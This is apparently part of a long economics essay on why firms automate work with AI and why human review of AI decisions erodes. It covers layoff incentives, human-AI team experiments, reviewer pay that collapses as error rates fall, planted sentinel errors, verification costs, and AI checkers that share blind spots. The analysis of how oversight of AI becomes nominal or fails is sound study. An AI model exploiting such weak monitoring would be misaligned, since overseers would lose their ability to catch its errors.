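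The most direct objection is to the result on basic income. A writer in Forward Future argues that the model treats the policy as a constant, so the finding that it changes nothing follows from that assumption. The writer thinks people with a secure income might pay extra for things made by humans, which would give firms a reason to keep staff. This is possible, but the essay's evidence is that Alaska's yearly payment to residents did not reduce employment, which concerns how much people work, not what firms automate. Falk and Tsoukalas say they have not judged every design of basic income.

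The automation tax works because its rate is the part of the loss that the firm ignores:

τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

In the example, the tax is 30% of the wage for each automated task when there are seven firms, and 35% when there are very many. It has to be higher still if AI raises output per task as well as saving wages. A tax office would have to measure how much each firm automates and estimate λ and η, which will change as workers find new jobs. Firms might also move the work abroad. The 10% automation tax in Acemoglu and colleagues' model offsets high taxes on labor, so it would be needed even if layoffs didn't reduce any firm's sales.

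### One market, one period, identical firms

The result depends heavily on the choice of λ = 0.5, which is too high for a single industry because claims handlers don't spend half their salaries on home insurance. A value of 0.05 might be more realistic, and insurers would then do best collectively by automating 66.5% of tasks, only slightly less than the 70% they choose in competition. Companies as a whole would still lose sales, because the handlers would also spend less at restaurants and clothes shops, but insurers would lose little by automating at the competitive level.

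Falk and Tsoukalas argue that the problem would be larger in a model with many industries, because layoffs in each industry reduce spending in all the others. Layoffs would have that effect, but a market wide enough to include most of what workers buy would also include much of what owners and AI suppliers buy, and the basic model assumes that owners spend nothing in it. When Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend half their profits there, the gap with seven firms again falls from 30 points to about 26, and with very many firms it hardly changes. They do not consider what happens if owners invest the other half, which would also employ people.

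In a version of the model where wages fall as firms lay people off, automation becomes less attractive, but each firm still bears the same fraction of the damage. Free entry does not remove the problem either, because new firms divide the market further. The model covers a single period, which is partly realistic because a firm cannot easily undo its investment in AI, but over the years workers retrain and η rises. The model also assumes identical firms for simplicity. In a real market, a company with 60% of sales would bear about 60% of the loss and limit its automation accordingly, while its small competitors would not.

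Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, lets prices adjust and tracks where the income from automation goes. Consumption falls if automation makes it harder for workers to gain skills, makes old equipment obsolete and enriches a few owners. It rises if productivity gains are larger, less equipment becomes obsolete and ownership is broader. A rough comparison with US data places the country near the boundary between these outcomes. This result also depends heavily on assumptions, since reversing the assumed effect on skills is enough to raise consumption substantially. The model doesn't include competition between firms to automate, so it tests the damage from automation but not why firms automate too much.

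In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) make a more damaging reply by questioning whether automating is a dominant strategy at all. A firm can rent AI by the use and stop paying when orders stop, but it must pay a team every month. In their model, a firm with a full team earns more from each additional customer than an automated firm does, because people can customise the work, verify it and take responsibility for it. But the automated firm can survive on fewer customers.

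Suppose, for illustration, that the local market is worth twice the firms' total payroll, that workers spend half their wages in it, and that wages do not change. Suppose also that a firm with a full team earns 30 cents more per dollar of market size, before wages, than an automated one. If AI can replace less than 52% of a team, every firm keeps its people. Above 60%, every firm automates. Between 52% and 60%, each firm keeps its team if the others keep theirs and automates if they automate, because layoffs shrink the market until it can no longer support a full team. The Layoff Trap covers the case above 60%, where each firm automates whatever the others do.

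The effect of a policy depends heavily on which region an economy is in. In the middle region, temporary support can help firms rebuild their teams, and once enough have done so, each has its own reason to keep its team. In the Layoff Trap, firms would resume automating as soon as the tax ended. However, the middle region is only eight points wide in this example, and Banerjee and Wang find that falling wages narrow it further. They also assume that firms earn more per customer with people than with AI, which becomes less likely as AI improves.

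Workers can also slow the race. Falk and Tsoukalas treat the cost of integration, k, as fixed, but AI often has to learn a job from the person who does it. In April 2026, Meta began recording its employees' keystrokes and screens to train its AI. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the program, and by June the company had scaled it back. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) starts from this case. In its model, a worker who is about to lose the job anyway has less to fear from dismissal, so the firm must pay more to get honest cooperation. Firms that pay only wages may then train AI more slowly, and adopt it less often, than would be efficient. This effect works against the Layoff Trap, and neither paper measures which is stronger.

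### Is there evidence of a race?

Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for an industry where profits fall while firms lay off large numbers of people, since a technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits. They concede that displacement has not yet reached the scale or speed this would require. They support their claim that competitive pressure speeds up adoption by citing *Forced to Change?* by Li, Huang and Shi (2025), which examines how AI investment relates to media exposure of a firm's labor problems. This is weak support for a race between competitors, because a company embarrassed by the press may well buy AI whatever its rivals are doing.

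Employment figures do not settle the question either. Fortune (2026) reported that Stanford researchers found employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to others since late 2022. The venture capital firm a16z replies that the same researchers found more entry-level work where AI helps people instead of replacing them. Even if AI caused the whole decline, firms might have cut those jobs simply to save money.

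Announced layoffs are even less informative. Block cut 40% of its workforce and Snap 16%, but *The Economics of AI Anxiety* (Brunner, 2026) argues that companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and that AI gave them a respectable excuse for layoffs. If so, they would have made the cuts whether or not their rivals used AI.

In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) think the bias towards automation comes partly from economic incentives and partly from a culture in computer science in which researchers see replacing people as the natural goal. If they are right, firms choose between a well-developed technology for replacing staff and a neglected one for helping them. Competition would then spread whatever researchers had built, and a tax on firms would not change researchers' preferences.

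### Rivalry and the human check

The Layoff Trap is about jobs and does not cover human oversight. Laying off a reviewer reduces consumer spending, as any layoff does, but competition also affects review more directly, because a firm that waits for approvals is slower and more expensive than one that does not.

In the earlier insurance example, a review at the 5% error rate saved the insurer $5 and cost $3. Suppose rival insurers start to settle claims in a minute, and the insurer now loses one customer, worth $300 in future profit, for every hundred claims that wait for a handler. That adds $3 to the cost of each review, bringing it to $6. The review now costs more than it saves, so the insurer drops it, even though the AI and the handler perform just as they did before.

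If every insurer kept its handlers, none would be slow by comparison, and each would be $2 a claim better off than if nobody reviewed anything. Whether this lasts depends on what the first insurer to drop review would gain. If faster payment would win it new customers worth more than $2 a claim, it will drop review whatever the others do, just as firms automate in the Layoff Trap. If the gain would be smaller, each insurer will keep reviewing claims as long as the others do. An agreed industry standard might be enough in the second case, but in the first it would need a penalty for breaking it. These figures, like those in the original example, are invented. Evidence on whether firms with more competitors check less of their AI's work would show which case is common, but the studies of jobs and layoffs cannot provide it.

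Less competition would not solve the separate problem of harm to outsiders. A monopolist limits layoffs because it bears all the resulting loss of sales. But a monopoly insurer that wrongly refuses a claim does not pay for the damp ceiling in the flat below, and neither would a group of insurers that agreed to act as one. The neighbor is not their customer, and so has no business to take elsewhere.

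Such harm can be far larger than the saving. *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (Neely, 2026) describes a model by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which tasks depend on each other. Making tasks worth 1% of the economy ten times more productive raises output by less than 1%, while making them ten times less productive cuts output by 68% at first. The gap depends on how tightly the model links tasks together. Neely's real examples come from November 2026, when a new router at one radio facility in Arkansas halted flights across the United States, and days later Delta's software for calculating aircraft weight and balance failed, delaying more than 1,000 flights. In both cases, much of the harm fell on passengers, who had no say over the system that failed, though neither case involved AI acting without review.

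Competition can also make checking more worthwhile for a firm. Part of the $200 that a wrongful refusal cost the insurer was lost business, which happens only if customers can go elsewhere. Without competitors, the same mistake might cost it $80. A review at the 5% error rate would then be worth $2, less than its $3 cost, so a monopolist would drop a check that a competitive insurer keeps. The airline telephone menus that Acemoglu complained of fit this pattern.

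For competition to work this way, customers have to notice mistakes. An insurance customer may believe a letter that wrongly refuses their claim, and someone comparing quotes can see the premium but not whether a person will read their claim file. Firms that openly sell verification, such as auditors, have more to gain from human review. They resemble the firms with full teams in Banerjee and Wang's model, which earn more per customer because people check the work. But they pay reviewers every month and pay for AI only when they use it, so a firm whose orders fall can save more by cutting reviewers than by cutting AI.

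## Do human reviewers make AI decisions better?

A human check is worth paying for only if it improves decisions. In most of the insurance examples so far, the claims handler was assumed to correct half of the AI's errors and seldom overturn a correct decision. But in several experiments, people who saw an AI's answer and then decided for themselves were right less often than the AI.

### Fact-checking with GPT-4o

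For *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked 1,501 ordinary Americans in July 2024 to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements, and beside each one was a probability that it was true. The researchers obtained these probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model, and adjusted them so that, for example, about 70% of the statements with a 70% rating were true. Participants could search the web, but the AI could not. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

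Agarwal and colleagues measured how often people classified statements correctly after seeing an AI's probability that each statement was true. People who combined that probability sensibly with their own research would do at least as well as if they had simply followed the AI, answering "true" when the probability was above 50% and "false" when it was below. But they did worse than this when the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%. At 81%, people were right about 79% of the time, when always answering "true" would have made them right 81% of the time. People did improve accuracy when the AI was unsure. At 50%, they were right 62% of the time, compared with the 50% they would have scored by following the AI.

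This suggests letting the AI decide on the statements it is confident about and giving people the rest. In September 2024 the researchers tested this and other arrangements with 2,000 new participants.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's prediction | 68.9% |
| People, with the prediction | 72.3% |
| People, with the prediction reduced to three levels | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
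| AI when confident, otherwise people without the prediction | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with the prediction | 74.9% |

Selective automation, in which the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, did best, and people had to examine fewer than half of the statements. Showing people the AI's prediction in the remaining cases added only 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be chance. A prediction near 50% gives a person little useful information. Having a person see the AI's prediction and decide every case, which many firms would consider careful, was less accurate than using the AI alone and took far more labor.

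People also made less effort when the AI gave a more extreme probability. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. This seems to explain little of their poor results. The larger problem was that they trusted their own research too much. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's neglect of the AI's figure would have added only 0.1.

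### Missed errors and wrong overrides

A reviewer can fail by letting a wrong decision through, which is a missed error, or by changing a correct one, which is a wrong override. If p is again the AI's error rate, d the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer spoils, review raises accuracy only if

p·d > (1 − p)·f

A reviewer who corrects half of an AI's errors can spoil at most 12.5% of its correct decisions before the benefit is gone, if the AI is wrong 20% of the time. The limit falls to 2.6% if the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and to 0.5% if it is wrong 1% of the time. As the AI improves, a reviewer who works just as well as before can therefore go from improving the results to making them worse, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to spoil.

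*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who saw the AI's answer 69%. The people who saw the AI's answer must therefore have spoiled more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones, by four in every 100 reviews. The researchers who ran the experiment also had people identify birds in photographs. People alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's help 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

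Managers in real firms make wrong overrides too. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examines 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work and let managers hire against its recommendations. An earlier version of the paper reports that, across 131 locations, the test increased the tenure of the people hired by about 15%. Among managers with similar applicants, those who overruled the test most made worse hires, which suggests they weren't generally acting on useful information the test had missed. Because the study compares managers, some individual exceptions may still have been wise, and tenure is only one sign of a good hire. The test was also much simpler than current AI. But these managers were filling real jobs, so the result is hard to dismiss as something that happens only in online experiments.

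Overrides can also affect groups unequally. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked people recruited online to predict how likely criminal defendants were to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Participants who saw a computer-generated risk score were still less accurate than the score, and they could not judge their own accuracy or the score's. The score also led them to raise their estimates more for Black defendants and lower them more for white defendants. A court that keeps a person in charge to correct an algorithm's bias could therefore introduce more bias.

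Reviewers often miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when their own knowledge or a quick check would show it is wrong. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's account of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications for mathematical ability. According to Mollick, recruiters with high-quality AI became careless, missed some brilliant applicants, and made worse decisions than recruiters with poor AI or none. Laziness is not the only possible explanation. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a model in which workers may rationally skip a check because they bear the effort of checking but not the full consequences of a mistake.

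Dell'Acqua's recruiters apparently trusted the AI too much, and the fact-checkers trusted it too little. Experienced radiologists have also given an AI too little weight, so the evidence doesn't show that professionals always make one mistake and amateurs the other. A firm cannot assume which way its reviewers will err. It has to measure both d and f, for instance by mixing cases with known answers into the reviewers' work.

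*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an online test of selective automation, in which clinicians used an AI that withheld the predictions most likely to mislead them. This partly reduced automation bias, but when the AI withheld a prediction, clinicians left more patients without treatment they needed than they did with no AI. The AI gave predictions for some conditions and not others, so clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The problem appeared among clinicians new to AI but not among those with experience of it, though the two groups may differ in other ways. An insurer that sends its uncertain claims to a handler should at least make clear that a claim without a recommendation may still have a problem.

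### Why a second opinion can make a decision worse

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays, in some cases with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged their answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many of the conditions have no definitive test. The AI, CheXpert, outperformed 78% of the radiologists. It is an image model from 2019, so its accuracy is no guide to that of current systems.

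Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average, and it slowed the radiologists down by about 4%. They did use the predictions, moving their own estimates closer to the AI's. This improved their diagnoses when the AI was confident that a condition was absent but worsened them when the AI was unsure, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The researchers trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight they should have. They also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image. Suppose half of a group of patients have a disease, and a certain shadow is three times as common in those who have it as in those who don't. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the chance of disease at 75%. If an AI also arrives at 75% from the same shadow, the radiologist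 has learned nothing new. But a radiologist who treats the AI's reading as independent evidence will multiply the odds by three again, from 3 to 1 up to 9 to 1, and conclude that the chance is 90%.

Giving the AI's prediction too little weight would not by itself make a radiologist's estimate worse, because the estimate still moves in the right direction. Counting the same evidence twice can move it too far or in the wrong direction. The best policy in this experiment therefore gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. When missing a disease was treated as harmful enough, radiologists took part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they did better without seeing the AI's prediction.

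*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out in theory when it matters that people double-count evidence they share with an AI. If the person and the AI rely on mostly different evidence, the AI's advice helps even someone who double-counts. With a moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI does harm and advice from a stronger one helps. With a large overlap, showing the person the advice is never best, and the firm should let either the person or the AI decide alone. In all three cases, the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people do not get better at using it, though people can learn. A firm can apply the model by asking what evidence a reviewer looks at that the AI has not already used. For example, a claims handler who reads only the AI's summary of the file has almost nothing to add.

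### A hundred experiments, and an objection to them

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
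| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, in tasks that involved a decision | −0.27 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

The first two rows explain much of the apparent disagreement in this field. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies from 2015 to 2025, is much more positive about human–AI teams, with most of the studies reporting benefits. Both results can be true if the benefits are relative to people working without AI. That comparison suits a hospital that must have a doctor make the diagnosis and is deciding whether to buy software. A firm deciding whether to remove the reviewer needs to compare the reviewed decisions with the AI's own, and on average the reviewed decisions are worse.

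In most of these experiments, the AI offers an answer and a person makes the final decision. Only three divided the work between the AI and the person in advance. The pooled result is therefore evidence against this particular kind of review, though it is the kind many firms mean when they promise a human in the loop.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Of the 74 papers behind the pooled result, the typical one had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten papers included any feedback. When participants had both feedback and an explanation of the AI's answer, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30, though the uncertainty is large). With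 explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse (g = −0.31). An explanation may merely make the AI more persuasive until people can find out when it is wrong. But these comparisons are between different studies, none of which varied feedback within an experiment.

The objection is fair, since many reviewers at work do get years of practice, but they may get little feedback. A claims handler who approves a wrongful refusal hears about it only if the claimant complains, and one who pays a false claim may never find out. Reviewers in such jobs could work for years under conditions much like those of the experiments. A firm could change this by investigating a random sample of closed claims and telling handlers the results.

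### What changes with a 2026 model?

All these experiments used AI that is now out of date. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how their fact-checking results would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. They gave the model web access, ran it on 5,000 of the statements, and used the behavior of the 2024 participants to predict how people would use its answers.

Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. If people saw its predictions and decided every case, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division of work between people and Sol would reach 86.7%, with people deciding 13.9% of the statements. With GPT-4o in place of Sol, people would decide 45.5%.

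With GPT-4o, the best division of work between people and the model added 2.3 correct answers per hundred statements, or about one for every 20 that people examined. With Sol, it would add about 0.4, or one for every 35. At $3 a check, as in the insurance example, each additional correct decision would cost about $105 with Sol, compared with about $60 with GPT-4o. That is still less than the $200 the insurer loses on an error, so checking a few well-chosen cases could save money, even though having people decide every case would make the results worse.

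The estimate may overstate how much people help. The researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database, so there were fewer real errors to correct. The calculation also assumes that people respond to a probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o, and that the statements that are hard for Sol are no harder for people. The researchers did not run a new test with human participants, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the direction of the change.

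### Sign-off in 1.2 seconds

In all these experiments, people at least looked at the cases. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had been rejecting claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Software flagged claims in which the test or treatment did not match a list of approved diagnoses, and a doctor then signed the refusals. According to internal records ProPublica obtained, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

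At that speed, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Since the doctors did not open the files, d must have been close to zero, and their signatures provided only nominal oversight.

Cigna disputed the report. It said the software was a simple code-matching tool, not AI, and sped up payment for routine low-cost tests. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they denied nobody care. Policyholders sued in California in July 2023, and in 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed.

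A firm may have legal reasons to keep even a cursory human sign-off. Wilson and colleagues note that some rights under European data-protection law apply only when a decision rests solely on automated processing, so involving a person even briefly may exempt a decision from them. They suggest asking what effect any "human in the loop" has and what evidence shows it. The rate at which reviewers override the AI is a reasonable place to start, although a low rate could mean either that the AI is nearly always right or that nobody is checking its decisions.

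### What people still add

Human reviewers help most clearly when they have information that the AI lacks. In the radiology experiment, the radiologists saw patients' clinical histories, but CheXpert's input did not include them. The histories improved diagnoses, even though CheXpert's predictions did not. For example, a cloudy patch on an X-ray often means pneumonia, but if the patient has no cough, cancer becomes more likely.

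This advantage can disappear when a firm gives the AI the same information. People would add an estimated 0.7 points or so to GPT-5.6 Sol without web access, and roughly half that with it. A handler who phones a claimant or inspects a damp ceiling has a more durable advantage, because the firm can't give the AI that information until someone collects it.

Selective automation is harder with rare cases because it depends on the AI being unsure when it is likely to be wrong. A person may recognise that a claim is unlike any the AI has seen, but only if the claim reaches them. Agarwal and colleagues could check GPT-4o's probabilities against thousands of statements from the same database, and they note that a firm can readjust such probabilities when conditions change slowly. After a sudden flood, the firm has no time to do this, and the AI may be confidently wrong about claims that no handler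 sees. Sending people a random sample of the confident cases would give some protection, though many of the checks would find nothing.

People also matter where a decision involves conflicting values, as when a judge weighs the risk of another crime against the harm of jailing someone who has not been convicted. A prediction can't make that trade-off, but it can change how people make it. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested 2,140 members of the public on simulated decisions about pretrial release and government loans. Risk scores made participants' predictions more accurate, but also changed how much weight they gave to risk. In the loan task they became more cautious and gave out 8.3% less aid. In the release task they reacted more strongly to risk, which increased the racial gap in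 detention by 1.9%. People who keep the final decision may therefore still weigh the values differently once they see a risk score.

Finally, a human reviewer can answer to the people a decision affects. Someone whose claim is denied can explain what the file left out, ask for a reason, and expect a reply from someone who can change the result. Experiments that count correct answers don't measure this. The healthcare review found that researchers often discussed accountability but rarely tested it, so the argument for this kind of review rests mostly on what people think they owe each other.

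Reviewers may also improve accuracy most when they hear appeals. Claimants who appeal bring new information, and their cases probably contain more errors than a random sample. If the AI were wrong in 30% of appealed claims, a handler who corrected half of the errors could wrongly reverse up to 21% of the correct decisions without reducing overall accuracy. If the AI were wrong in only 5% of claims, that limit would be 2.6%. An insurer that moved its handlers from approving every claim to hearing appeals might well correct more errors with fewer people, but it would not correct errors against claimants who never appeal.

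## Why does human review become harder to sustain as AI gets more reliable?

When an AI makes fewer errors, a reviewer has fewer to catch, so each check is worth less. A firm should stop paying for checks that find nothing, but better AI can also end checks that are still worth their cost. Reviewers have less reason to look carefully, more output to check, and less practice at the work they are supposed to judge.

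### Paying someone to find rare errors

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study operations at the Wharton School, call the first of these problems the human–AI contracting paradox. A firm usually can't see how carefully a reviewer reads a file, so it pays for results. But when the AI is nearly always right, so is the result, whether or not the reviewer looked.

Suppose that checking a claim properly, instead of just clicking "approve", costs the reviewer $1 worth of effort and catches 80% of the AI's errors. If the AI's error rate is p, a check raises the chance of a correct result by 0.8p. A bonus for each correct result therefore makes checking worthwhile for the reviewer only if it is at least

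1/(0.8p)

| AI error rate | Bonus needed for each correct result | What the check saves the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | $16.00 |
| 1% | $125 | $1.60 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | $0.16 |

The last column assumes that an error costs the insurer $200, as in the earlier examples. At a 10% error rate, the insurer can afford the bonus. At 0.1%, the check isn't worth the $1 of effort it takes. At 1%, the check is worth doing because it saves $1.60, but the insurer would have to pay $125 on almost every claim to get it done. With these numbers, the check is worth doing but the insurer can't afford the bonus at any error rate between about 0.6% and 9%.

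Nearly all of the $125 is a rent, because a reviewer who approved everything unread would still collect it 99% of the time. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, describe a similar effect in finance, where better AI raises workers' rents by making an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks. Such rents give firms another reason to automate the job.

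According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Bastani and Cachon conclude that a rational firm may put off using better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. A simple example shows how the last choice can make sense. Say each error costs a firm $10,000, and reviewers are as before. With an AI that errs in 1.2% of cases, the firm does best to drop review and lose an average of $120 a case, because a bonus large enough to prevent most of those errors would cost $104 and the errors reviewers still missed would cost another $24. With an AI that errs in 2.5% of cases, a $50 bonus is enough, and missed errors cost another $50, for a total of about $100. The firm therefore prefers the less reliable AI, and its customers should too, because 0.5% of the final decisions are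 wrong instead of 1.2%.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the problem extends beyond simple bonuses. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct results, and reviewers care only about their average pay, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Under any other rule that depends only on which results prove correct, including spot checks and bonuses for a high overall score, the required pay grows at least in proportion to log(1/p), and faster if reviewers dislike risk. In both cases, the required pay rises without limit as p approaches zero.

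The difference between the two results matters a great deal in practice. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p grows a hundredfold, while log(1/p) only triples. The theorem also applies to a reviewer with a fixed number of tasks, but a firm can judge larger batches as errors become rarer. At a 0.1% error rate, the insurer could pay about $2,220 whenever a batch of 1,000 claims turned out to contain no errors after review. A reviewer who checked every claim would earn this 82% of the time, compared with 37% for one who checked none. Checking every claim would therefore raise the reviewer's average pay by about $1,000, enough to cover the effort of 1,000 checks. The insurer would pay an average of about $1.82 a claim instead of $1,250. But careful reviewers would go unpaid for almost one batch in five, and the insurer would have to find out the truth about all 1,000 claims, which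 is largely what it hired the reviewer to do.

Fines would also be cheaper than bonuses, but the proofs exclude them by assuming that pay never falls below zero. A $125 fine for each error gives a reviewer the same reason to check as a $125 bonus for each correct result. Few employees would accept the fine, because at a 1% error rate even a careful reviewer who handles ten claims an hour would miss an error about every 50 hours. The threat of dismissal has the same drawback, because the firm would soon dismiss its careful reviewers too.

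Yin and colleagues propose that firms plant errors in what they call sentinel tasks. Suppose the insurer plants an error in 5% of claims and pays $25 for each one a reviewer catches. Checking a claim then earns the reviewer an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $25 = $1, however rarely the AI itself makes mistakes. The insurer pays that $1, plus the cost of preparing the planted cases and keeping them away from real customers. It can create these cases by altering the AI's output or reusing the AI's past mistakes. Reused mistakes are harder for reviewers to tell from ordinary cases.

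Yin and colleagues tried the method on survey and protein data and report that it reached the same statistical precision for 70–80% less money. However, they assumed how reviewers' effort would respond to pay and did not observe any reviewers, so this is weak evidence about how real people would behave. Planted errors also reward reviewers for finding mistakes the firm already knows about, so a reviewer could become very good at spotting those and still miss a new kind.

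All these models assume that people check only when it pays, but many claims handlers also care whether a claimant gets a fair decision. That motive costs the insurer nothing. However, the Wharton article warns that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when the AI rarely fails. Dell'Acqua's experiment gives this some support, because recruiters became careless when they had high-quality AI. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel", according to Harvard D3. The experiment is not evidence that a bonus would restore their attention.

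### Work that is cheaper to do than to check

Paying for results is possible only if someone can find out whether a result was right. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this will become the main limit on what firms can safely hand over to AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) In their model, the cost of having AI do a task falls as computing power grows, but the cost of verifying the result depends on people:

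cost to verify = w · t / S

Here w is an expert's wage, S is the stock of human experience, and t is the delay before anyone can tell whether the result was right. A programmer learns of some errors in milliseconds, while an investor in a start-up may wait years. An insurer finds out whether a repair estimate was accurate when the builder's bill arrives, but may not know for decades whether insuring a house against floods was wise. Catalini and colleagues count the whole delay as a cost, even though nobody is working for most of it, because the person who approved the decision remains answerable for it.

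In the model, a firm gives a task to AI if that costs less than the wage. It verifies the result if checking costs less than its verification budget, which is the most it is willing to pay to be sure of the result. These two conditions divide all tasks into four zones. The percentages here are invented to illustrate the definitions.

| | People can affordably check it | People cannot affordably check it |
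|---|---|---|
| AI can do it cheaply | Safe Industrial Zone (30%) | Runaway Risk Zone (30%) |
| AI cannot do it cheaply | Human Artisan Zone (30%) | Pure Tacit Zone (10%) |

The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can affordably check. In the table, both shares are 60%, so the gap is zero, yet half of what AI can do cheaply would go unchecked. Catalini and colleagues concede that the gap is a net figure and that the danger comes from the Runaway Risk Zone, the tasks that AI can do cheaply but people can't affordably check. They still use the gap as a gauge because it converges with the size of the zone as AI improves. If AI could do everything in the table cheaply, the gap and the zone would both be 40%.

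A firm can still profit from using AI in the Runaway Risk Zone because it keeps the savings on wages, while much of the harm may fall on others. Catalini and colleagues add that one firm's verification produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that help others. Each firm pays the full cost of its own checking but gets only part of the benefit, so firms together do too little checking.

They also expect the supply of capable checkers to shrink. Junior staff become experts partly by doing routine work, so if AI does that work, fewer people will be able to judge it later. They call this the Missing Junior Loop. In the simplest version of the model, experience settles at the level where work and practice replace what people forget. If AI does half the work and nothing replaces the lost practice, experience eventually falls by half, and the cost of checking every task doubles.

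The Codifier's Curse affects people who are already experts. When a lawyer corrects a contract drafted by AI, the correction becomes training data, which makes the lawyer's checking cheaper to automate. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb made a similar point about overrides. Catalini and colleagues add that an expert gains little by refusing to cooperate, because a competitor with similar knowledge will take the money. They treat the outcome as inevitable, which seems too strong, since Meta employees who petitioned together against the recording of their keystrokes got the program scaled back.

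The paper proves from its formulas that more computing power enlarges the share of tasks AI can do cheaply, that less routine work leads to less experience, and that less experience makes verification more expensive. But the formulas themselves are assumed, not estimated from data. The gap widens in the model because computing power grows while nothing shortens the delay before errors come to light, though the paper accepts that better monitoring tools could shorten it. The paper also assumes, rather than derives, the equation in which unchecked AI gradually departs from what people want. It discusses the Codifier's Curse only in a remark, outside the core model.

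In the core model, more computing power also lets AI do more tasks without lowering its error rate on the tasks it already does. By the earlier rule for when review pays, a check is worth at most p·d·L to the firm, so the most the firm would spend on checking falls with the error rate p. If p fell far enough, the firm would stop checking even if verification became no more expensive, but the unchecked work would also do less harm. The economy Catalini and colleagues describe, full of output that only looks useful, depends on AI becoming cheaper and more widespread without becoming correspondingly more trustworthy.

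Some work is also much easier to check than to do. Catalini and colleagues give the examples of mathematical proofs and protein shapes, where people can confirm an answer without understanding how the AI found it. Their argument applies best to work like business strategy, where a wrong answer can look good for years.

### Can AI check AI?

A firm that finds human checking too expensive can have a second AI do it. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to try this, and they warn that it will create false confidence. If both AIs have the same blind spots, the second will approve the first one's mistakes. In their model, using AI as the checker multiplies the speed at which the system drifts from human intentions. They assume this multiplier is much larger than one but do not estimate it.

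A rough calculation suggests that shared blind spots are a serious problem, but that AI checkers are still worth using. Suppose an AI errs in 2% of claims, and the insurer adds a checker that catches 80% of errors. If the two systems fail independently, 0.4% of claims still go wrong. If half of the errors come from shared blind spots, the checker misses all of those and catches 80% of the rest, so 1.2% of claims go wrong, three times as many as the insurer expects but still fewer than with no checker. A human reviewer who caught half of the errors would leave 1%, and would cost $3 a claim.

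The AI check does harm if the insurer believes the 0.4% figure and drops other safeguards because of it. A human reviewer who could catch half of the 1.2% would prevent three times as many errors as the insurer thinks.

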